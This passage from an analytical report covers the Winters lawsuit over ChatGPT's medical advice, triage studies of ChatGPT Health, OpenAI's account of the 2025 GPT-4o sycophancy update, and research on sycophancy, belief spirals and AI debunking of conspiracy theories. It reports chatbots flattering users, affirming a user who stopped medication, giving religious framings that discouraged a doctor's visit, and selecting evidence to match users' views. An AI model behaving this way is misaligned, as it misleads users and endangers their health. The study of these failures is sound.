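According to the complaint, OpenAI turned on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations by default, and Winters left it on. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it called "dreaming", that compiles memories from past chats without the user asking. The memories about Winters described him as "faith-centered" and analytical, and noted that he "uses scripture and prayer to sustain hope". Another recorded his belief that people should focus on trusting God more, rather than themselves.

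His lawyers argue that ChatGPT's memory feature carried the language of his Bible study into its medical answers. ChatGPT told him that when he stood again, it would be because he had been "faithful in the recliner". It supported his wish to withdraw from people with the remark that "even Jesus needed a garden". It also called some stretches and breathing exercises he had completed "a form of worship". The Next Web presents that last phrase as praise for staying at home, but in the complaint it refers to the exercises.

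ChatGPT's most consequential reply seems to be the one it gave when Winters admitted that he was afraid: "Fear feels like wisdom right now — but it's not always the voice of God." After weeks of dizziness his fear was reasonable, and it might have led him to see a doctor, but the reply gave him a religious reason to overrule it. Because Winters thought he should trust God more than himself, going to the hospital could begin to look like a lapse of faith, and a medical argument would not have answered that worry.

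It is unclear how much of this came from ChatGPT's memory. A pastor may well write in religious terms, and language models readily match a user's style within a single conversation. OpenAI's logs might show which stored details ChatGPT drew on. The lawyers also allege that the religious language served to keep Winters using the product, but the quotations are evidence only of the replies' tone, not of the company's motive. The June exchanges came after OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so that update alone cannot explain them.

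Memory could also have helped him. ChatGPT had a long record of his symptoms, including the dizziness, the crawling and the weeks without much movement. Taken together, these would have given it good grounds for sending him to a doctor.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the emergency

The complaint contains two medical explanations, and ChatGPT's role is different in each. The hospital's doctors concluded that the embolism developed because Winters moved so little. If so, ChatGPT's advice to stay in the recliner helped cause it. But the doctors also thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. Winters appears to accept this in a Tech Justice Law press release, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, where he mentions "serious symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks". In that case, he was already ill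 before he began staying in the recliner, and ChatGPT mainly delayed the diagnosis.

Both explanations may be partly right, since immobility could have made existing clots worse. But the second is a problem for the lawsuit because it suggests that the emergency crew missed the same illness on 8 June. The crew's professional opinion also gave Winters a reason to stay at home, and he might have done so for a while without any chatbot. It gave him much less reason to stay there for five weeks, even after he could no longer walk to the bathroom.

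Winters's lawyers chose the quotations from several hundred messages, and they paraphrase much of what he wrote. The full record may contain more advice to see a doctor, or worse replies than the ones they quote. The lawyers also seem to have reused wording from other cases. The complaint refers to a "fatal injury" and to "conspiratorial convictions" during a mental health crisis, but Winters survived and does not claim to have believed in any conspiracy.

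Winters is alleged to have avoided care before any doctor had assessed his dizziness, and Joe Riley to have refused a treatment that his oncologist had recommended. Riley was certain and kept waiting after researchers told him he was wrong, but Winters seems to have been undecided. By his account, he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was sure he did not need a doctor, told it about other people's objections, and called an ambulance when he could hardly breathe. A single firm reply might have been enough to send him to the hospital, so it is easier to believe that ChatGPT affected what he did. But the evidence about Winters comes from lawyers seeking damages, and the evidence about Riley from a son who openly doubts his own conclusion.

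### OpenAI's reply and the state of the lawsuit

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. In the same statement, which The Next Web quotes from the news site Futurism, the company objected to treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions". That objection is the stronger point, given the emergency crew's verdict and the years of frustrating appointments. The disclaimer is true, but it does not explain why ChatGPT offered a diagnosis and doses. OpenAI also invites people to upload medical records to ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026.

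Winters makes eight legal claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, with each fault argued both as negligence and under strict liability, which does not require him to prove carelessness. In the fifth, he alleges that OpenAI broke California's laws against practising medicine without a licence and against AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional. The law on AI systems took effect around 1 January 2026, nearly six months after the embolism, so it may be hard to apply to his case. In the other three, he alleges unfair business practices, negligence by Altman personally in rushing the safety work on GPT-4o, and a violation of the privacy of his own mind under the state constitution.

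Winters is seeking damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to end conversations in which a user needs immediate medical help and to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment. Such refusals would have blocked the dysautonomia diagnosis, but they might also have blocked the October 2024 answer about his numb thigh, which told him to consult a healthcare provider. He also asks the court to make OpenAI destroy GPT-4o, which it has since retired, and pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

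In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped twelve earlier lawsuits against OpenAI for joint management. OpenAI supported this, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it. ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's case has since joined them. As of December 2026, there is no known ruling on whether OpenAI is liable for what happened to him.

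### What people decide after asking a chatbot

A randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gives better evidence than a single lawsuit of how often chatbots lead people to the wrong decision. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, more than 1,200 people worked through clinical scenarios, and those who relied on chatbots chose the correct course of action less than half the time, which was no better than with a Google search.

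The chatbots did much better when researchers gave them the full clinical details directly, making the correct diagnosis in 94% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since recognising a condition is different from knowing how urgently to act on it. Still, the summary attributes much of the real-world error to the conversations, in which users left out symptoms and the chatbots failed to ask about them.

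The comparison with a search suggests that, on average, the chatbots gave people no advantage. But an average could hide a few people whom a chatbot badly misled, and the participants were dealing with scenarios, not with months of their own illness. Missing information also explains less in Winters's case, since he had supplied blood pressure readings, laboratory results and a photograph taken from the floor.

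### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

The other study tested the product that Winters wants the court to suspend. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, asked it how urgently patients in short written cases needed care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another with findings such as laboratory results. They then varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 16 variants of each version, or 960 responses in all. Three physicians decided the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines. For half of the cases, only one level was correct:

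| Correct advice | Written cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale. It told many people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. More seriously, in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

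That percentage has attracted most of the attention, and it rests on only two medical conditions. One was a severe asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health rated as less than an emergency in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, where it did so in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made this mistake in none of 128 responses. If we combine the two tests, the error rate falls to about a sixth:

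(28 + 5 + 0) ÷ (32 + 32 + 128) = 33 ÷ 192 ≈ 17%

Both the 52% and the 17% depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general. The pattern of results is more informative. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with classic symptoms but did poorly when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. In one asthma case it identified a warning sign in the patient's blood, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. If Winters already had his clots in June, they would have been this less obvious kind of emergency.

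The researchers also tested the effect of having family or friends in the scenario play down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of urgency were both reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable. Winters's church urged him to get help, so this result does not explain the replies he received. It might be relevant if he told ChatGPT that the emergency crew had found him stable.

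His lawyers cite the study but misdescribe part of it. They write that ChatGPT Health advised going to an emergency room less reliably as the medical crisis became more acute. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that reversed pattern for a suicide-helpline banner, which appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

OpenAI objected that people do not use ChatGPT Health this way. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message. The criticism is partly fair, because the researchers made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels, which left no room for advice such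 as "go now if your breathing gets worse".

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users would probably do worse, because they leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. The Oxford study supports this. A conversation helps only if the chatbot asks the right questions, and in that study the chatbots often did not. Winters exchanged hundreds of messages with an earlier model, which could have asked about his legs, his breathing or how long he had been sitting still.

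Newer models may handle such cases better. ChatGPT Health had failed most often on severe asthma, and *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These rates are not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's because the questions differed.

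## Why chatbots agree with users, and what agreement does to belief

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them. According to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), people on Reddit discussed how ChatGPT seemed to encourage users who had stopped taking their medication, with answers such as "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey."

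At least one exchange of this kind began as a demonstration. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) attributes a prompt that opens "I've stopped taking my medications" to an account that often criticises AI and had posted it as an example. The replies are good evidence of how the model responded to a user who said they had stopped treatment, but they don't show that anyone stopped because of the model.

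Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. It then published two explanations that together give an unusually detailed account of how a company can unintentionally train a model to agree with people.

### How user ratings can reward agreement

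A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. The model starts by learning from examples of ideal responses. Next, it writes its own responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people rate agreeable answers even slightly higher than frank ones, RLHF will push the model towards agreement, even if nobody wants flattery.

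OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a user writes that she has stopped her tablets because she doesn't trust her doctor. A frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and an admiring reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total, the frank reply wins:

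Frank: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82
Admiring: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.66

If the two count equally, the admiring reply wins:

Frank: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70
Admiring: (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.75

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI reports a similar shift. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

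OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. With medical advice, a user can give a reply a thumbs-up within seconds but may not find out for weeks whether stopping her tablets was a mistake, and by then she is unlikely to change her rating.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI and thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

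OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. This was a poor safeguard, because testing whether users like a model tends to miss faults that they like. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

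User ratings are probably not the only reason chatbots agree with users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or may continue the conversation in the most consistent way. A friendly manner can also contribute. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested models on the same questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". Models trained to sound warmer agreed with the wrong opinion more often. Some models were trained to be colder, and their accuracy held steady or improved, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. This is a difficulty for medicine, because a patient who has felt dismissed may particularly want warmth.

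Restoring the earlier GPT-4o did not remove these other causes, which may be why the June replies in Scott Winters's lawsuit are still so agreeable.

### How models score on sycophancy tests in 2026

Results reported in 2026 range from almost no sycophancy to a great deal, largely because the tests measure different things. The lowest rates come from tests of simple facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept insisting on a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it, so a user who kept asking might eventually get the answer they wanted.

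Models did much worse on medical images and case descriptions. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested them with misleading hints that pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis. When the hint sounded authoritative, ChatGPT abandoned an estimated 52.1% of the diagnoses it had otherwise got right. Grok abandoned 14.3% of its correct diagnoses after a plainer misleading hint. Sticking to a judgement about an X-ray is harder than sticking to the fact that a square has four sides, and most disputes between patients and doctors are more like the X-ray. But deference to authority could also lead a chatbot to agree with the doctor, if the user tells it what the doctor said.

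Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged and gave praise only where it was due. In the results, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Health was not among the topics with exceptionally high rates. Some conversations cover several topics, however, and Winters's combined illness, marriage and faith.

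None of these tests directly measures how a model responds to "I don't trust my hospital". A model could hold firm on every medical fact and still tell the user that she was right to walk out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user, including the user's actions and self-image. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you", which affirms the user even though it contradicts what the user said.

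### One-sided facts and political opinions

The most useful experiments on how agreement affects opinions are the three in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which involved 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the details of each.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to validate the participant's views on gun control and another to question those views. A third version discussed gun control without special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their view of gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three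 other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable one did the opposite. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, relative to the control group, extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points with the agreeable chatbot and fell by 2.28 points with the disagreeable one. As in Ruth's invented case, certainty rose more than extremity, by 4.04 points with the agreeable chatbot. These changes are small, but they came from one brief conversation.

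In the third experiment, the researchers separated the effect of a chatbot telling people they are right from the effect of it giving them facts that support their side. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and assigned 1,183 people to an agreeable or disagreeable chatbot that either gave facts or did not. The agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Being told they were right mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

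So a company could remove every compliment from its chatbot's replies and still leave in the facts that change opinions. Four real cases of misdiagnosis give a patient the kind of justification that Kunda described, while "You are so brave to question your doctor" gives her very little to use in an argument with her doctor. Compliments may still matter indirectly, because someone who enjoys a conversation is more likely to come back for more facts.

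Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred talking to the agreeable ones. Distrustful people may therefore stop seeing a chatbot as neutral once it defends the hospital, which weakens the hope that they will listen to it because it has no stake there.

However, the version of GPT-4o without special instructions, which was the closest to what people ordinarily use, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The experiments show what an agreeable chatbot can do to political opinions, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots do it. Developers may have trained their models to be especially even-handed on subjects like gun control, and may have taken less care with a complaint about a local clinic.

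### Agreement in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in March 2026, is about personal conflicts and did not test beliefs about medicine, science or government. Its first part measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these writers had, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

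The researchers' headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the general requests, they describe the models' 48% lead as a difference from the human rate of 39%, which puts the models at about 87%. A proportional increase of 48% would put them at only 58%.

The second part was three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the situation, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who received endorsement and people who received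 disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither using a warm style nor telling people that a reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgements, although people trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them. Those who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more. Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better and were more willing to return for advice, which gives developers a commercial reason not to change the behaviour.

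The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, presumably because they already knew a lot about those conflicts and had firmer opinions. A patient's distrust after years of bad appointments may be even harder to change. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So we cannot tell how much of each difference came from endorsement making people more self-righteous and how much came from disapproval making them less so.

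Some of the same researchers have since looked at longer use. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If talking to family starts to feel like hard work by comparison, a rushed doctor's appointment might too, although patients don't have the same close relationship with a doctor and don't usually go for company.

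### When agreement counts as evidence

A chatbot's agreement can mislead people who want to be flattered, but it can also mislead someone who reasons carefully if she mistakes it for independent evidence.

Bayes' rule describes how a careful reasoner should change her mind. She expresses her belief as odds, then multiplies them by how much likelier the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 60% chance that her doctor is wrong. Her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. She tells a chatbot about her suspicion, and it agrees. She assumes that such a reply is three times as likely if the doctor really is wrong. After three agreeing replies, which she treats as independent, her odds are:

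1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5

Odds of 40.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 40.5 ÷ 41.5, or about 98%. She has gone from suspicion to near certainty in three messages, and her arithmetic is correct.

Her mistake is using a multiplier of 3. If the chatbot agrees with whatever she suggests, it is just as likely to agree when the doctor is right as when the doctor is wrong. The correct multiplier is then 1, so her belief should stay at 60% however many times the chatbot agrees.

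Many chatbots probably fall somewhere in between. One might agree automatically in half of its replies and give its honest opinion in the other half. Suppose that opinion supports her 75% of the time when the doctor is wrong and 25% of the time when the doctor is right. The chatbot would then agree with her 87.5% of the time if the doctor is wrong and 62.5% of the time if the doctor is right, so each agreeing reply should multiply her odds that the doctor is wrong by only 1.4.

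| The chatbot | Multiplier | After one reply | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only honest opinions | 3 | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| Agrees automatically half the time | 1.4 | 68% | 75% | 80% |
| Always agrees | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the replies are not independent, even the top row overstates how confident the patient should be. All three come from the same model, which was given only her account. If the second and third replies repeat the first, her confidence should stay at 82%.

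She could roughly estimate the right multiplier by starting a new conversation and claiming that the doctor is right. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to agree whether someone suggests that films are getting longer or shorter. If the chatbot supports both of her claims, she learns that it tends to agree with her but gets no evidence about whether her doctor is right.

### The rule-discovery experiment

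Batista and Griffiths turn this idea into a general argument. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a hypothesis. An honest chatbot picks examples according to how often they occur in the world, and a user who sees enough of them will usually get closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples according to how likely they would be if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and treats them as ordinary evidence.

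The mathematics has a surprising result. On average across users, belief in any hypothesis *h* after an example is the same as it was before:

average of *p*(*h* | first evidence, new example) = *p*(*h* | first evidence)

Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that a hospital is hiding something. In the model, about 60 of them tell the chatbot that the hospital is hiding something, and about 40 say it isn't. The chatbot gives each person examples that support what they said. If this continues, about 60 become convinced that the hospital is hiding something and about 40 that it isn't. The average belief is still about 60%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change, even though nearly everyone had become certain without good evidence.

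To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Participants told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, saw another set of numbers, and repeated this until they had made three guesses.

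The chatbot was GPT-5.1, and its instructions varied. It gave some participants numbers that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. It gave others numbers that did not fit their guess but followed the real rule, such as 2, 8, 14. A third group saw random even numbers unrelated to their guess, and a fourth used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which numbers to choose.

| Numbers the participant saw | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
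|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

By default, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. People became a little more confident, and very few were right. In another group, where the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about the numbers, 11.8% found the rule. As in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise. The examples could mislead people without being false, since 8, 10, 12 does obey the rule.

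The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between people who saw numbers that fit their guess and people who saw numbers that contradicted it could have been chance. The largest difference, between random numbers and GPT-5.1's own choice, was clear, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. About 70% of people who saw random numbers also failed to find the rule, but they became less sure of their guesses, which was appropriate because the guesses were wrong.

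A five-minute number puzzle also has little in common with fear about a diagnosis. Batista and Griffiths say deep-seated beliefs may be harder to shift, but they suspect the effect could be stronger on sensitive subjects, where developers train models to avoid giving offence. Rathje and colleagues' result for GPT-4o without special instructions is some evidence against that suspicion, at least for politics.

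### A model of belief spirals

The puzzle lasted three rounds, but some people talk to a chatbot for months. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of bizarre ideas after long exchanges with chatbots. One organisation had documented almost 300 such cases. The paper's running example is a more ordinary one, a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe.

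In each round, the simulated user voices an opinion at random, weighted by her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of news, for example a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she voiced, and invents something if necessary. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule and voices another opinion.

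The user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, when they are in fact safe. Each piece of news is weak evidence that multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. To become 99% sure, she would need twelve more reports of danger than of safety, which would bring her odds to about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues treat 99% as the point at which someone might act, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than one user in a hundred would ever become that sure.

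A sycophantic chatbot makes this far more common because a few early reports of danger make the user more likely to voice fear, which prompts the chatbot to report more danger. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became that sure. The chatbot was not designed to turn users against vaccines, and the same process made other users certain that vaccines were safe. A user who was already distrustful would be more likely to become certain that vaccines were dangerous.

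The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they restricted the chatbot to true reports, though it could still choose which ones to mention. This helped, but users still reached false certainty more often than with an impartial chatbot. Next, they told users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that users could judge from its replies how far to trust it. This also helped, especially with the most sycophantic chatbots, whose sycophancy was easier to detect. Moderately sycophantic ones still misled some users.

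Even the two remedies together did not eliminate the problem. A chatbot that presented true reports selectively misled users who had been warned more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to spot. Joe Riley's habit of checking his sources would have protected him mainly against fabrication.

The simulation shows that flawless reasoning is not enough to protect people, but it cannot be used to estimate how many real people are at risk. For 100 rounds, the simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. A real patient can also learn from her family, a nurse and her own symptoms, any of which might interrupt the spiral.

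The level of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues estimate it at 50% to 70%, based on SycEval, a 2025 test of whether models change their answers after a user objects. Iyer explains that SycEval counts a change as sycophantic even when the user was right. Batista and Griffiths report that 58.2% of cases counted as sycophantic, but the model went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Many of the other changes could have been sensible corrections, so the true level may be well below 50%. Iyer adds that models gave up correct answers most often when the user's objection included a citation, which is worrying for patients who bring research papers.

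### From these experiments to distrust of institutions

Rathje and colleagues measured opinions about policy, Cheng and colleagues measured judgements about personal conflicts, and Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle. Chandra and colleagues ran a simulation and used vaccines only as an illustration. None of the four studies measured trust in a hospital, a health agency or a government, so applying their results to institutional distrust requires several assumptions.

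Chatbots may often disagree with distrustful people about medicine and science. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) presents Cheng and colleagues' findings alongside an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. If so, a chatbot may push back when a user claims that a vaccine is dangerous. But researchers at Penn State found that a model mirrored a user's political views more when it could infer them accurately from the conversation. Where distrust of health agencies follows party lines, a chatbot might infer that distrust before the user mentions medicine.

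Another assumption is that agreement on one matter carries over to another. A chatbot might tell a patient that her drug is safe and also that her doctor treated her badly. The first statement supports medical advice, and the second may well be true, in which case it is not sycophancy. The patient still has to decide whether a doctor who dismissed her pain is likely to be wrong about the drug, and whether the whole hospital is like him, though the chatbot may draw those conclusions for her.

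We also have to assume that a change in attitude would affect what people do about their health. The nearest measure in these experiments is willingness to repair a personal conflict. With a friend that might mean apologising, while with a doctor it usually means booking another appointment, even when the doctor was at fault. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people whose chatbot took their side were about half a point less willing to repair the conflict, on a seven-point scale, than people whose chatbot did not. A drop of that size would make no difference to most patients, but it might keep someone who was already close to giving up on her doctor from going back.

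## Chatbots that argue believers out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot that agrees with people can make them more certain of what they already think. In a debunking dialogue, researchers instruct a chatbot to argue against a user's false belief instead. They have mostly tried this on conspiracy theories, many of which accuse a government or health agency of a secret plot. Earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had discouraging results. O'Mahony and colleagues' 2023 review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, found that exercises encouraging analytical thinking had only small effects.

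### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with Americans recruited and paid online. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only participants who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher. The most common subject was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and others included the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 presidential election.

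The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The rest had a control conversation with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. In the debunking dialogues, the researchers gave the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. The conversation lasted three rounds, or 8.4 minutes on average, and participants then rated their sentence again.

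In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4% after a debunking dialogue and by 1.0% after a control conversation. The debunking dialogue lowered belief ratings by 16.8 points more than the control, after adjusting for people's starting beliefs. Participants had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have suggested ideas to them. The second, larger experiment left out that list, and the difference was 12.3 points.

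The headline figure of about 20% is easy to misread. It is a proportional fall in the average rating, not the share of people who gave up their theory. If the average drops from 84 to 67, for example, the fall is:

(84 − 67) ÷ 84 ≈ 20%

An average of 67 is still well on the believing side of the scale. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most believers became less sure of their theory but still rated it at 50 or higher.

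However, the drop in belief lasted, with no significant rebound when the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. About a third had dropped out by the second follow-up, but they had begun with similar beliefs to those who stayed. This is a better result than research on the continued influence effect might suggest, but the rebuttals usually left some of the belief in place, which fits that research.

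Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. For theories on the list of 15 that a participant had believed but not discussed, belief fell by 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and 3.3 points after a control conversation, and a difference of about 5 points remained two months later. The evidence that people had learned to judge such claims better is weak. The list also included three real conspiracies, such as the tobacco industry's, and the gap between belief in true and false theories widened by only 1.5 points, which could have been due to chance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones on their own.

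A persuasive chatbot does harm if its claims are false. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from a selection of the conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. That is far better than the medical sources cited in Joe Riley's case would suggest, probably because so much has been written about famous conspiracy theories. A model has much less text to draw on when a patient asks about a rare complication of leukaemia.

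About 1.2% of participants in the second experiment named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but with so few people the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a model would talk someone out of a warranted suspicion.

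### What the correction changed

The published article reported 2,190 believers. The researchers later learned of problems with the data, and *Science*, which had published the article, issued a formal warning to readers. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two errors. The researchers had not applied the rules for excluding participants as the article described, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

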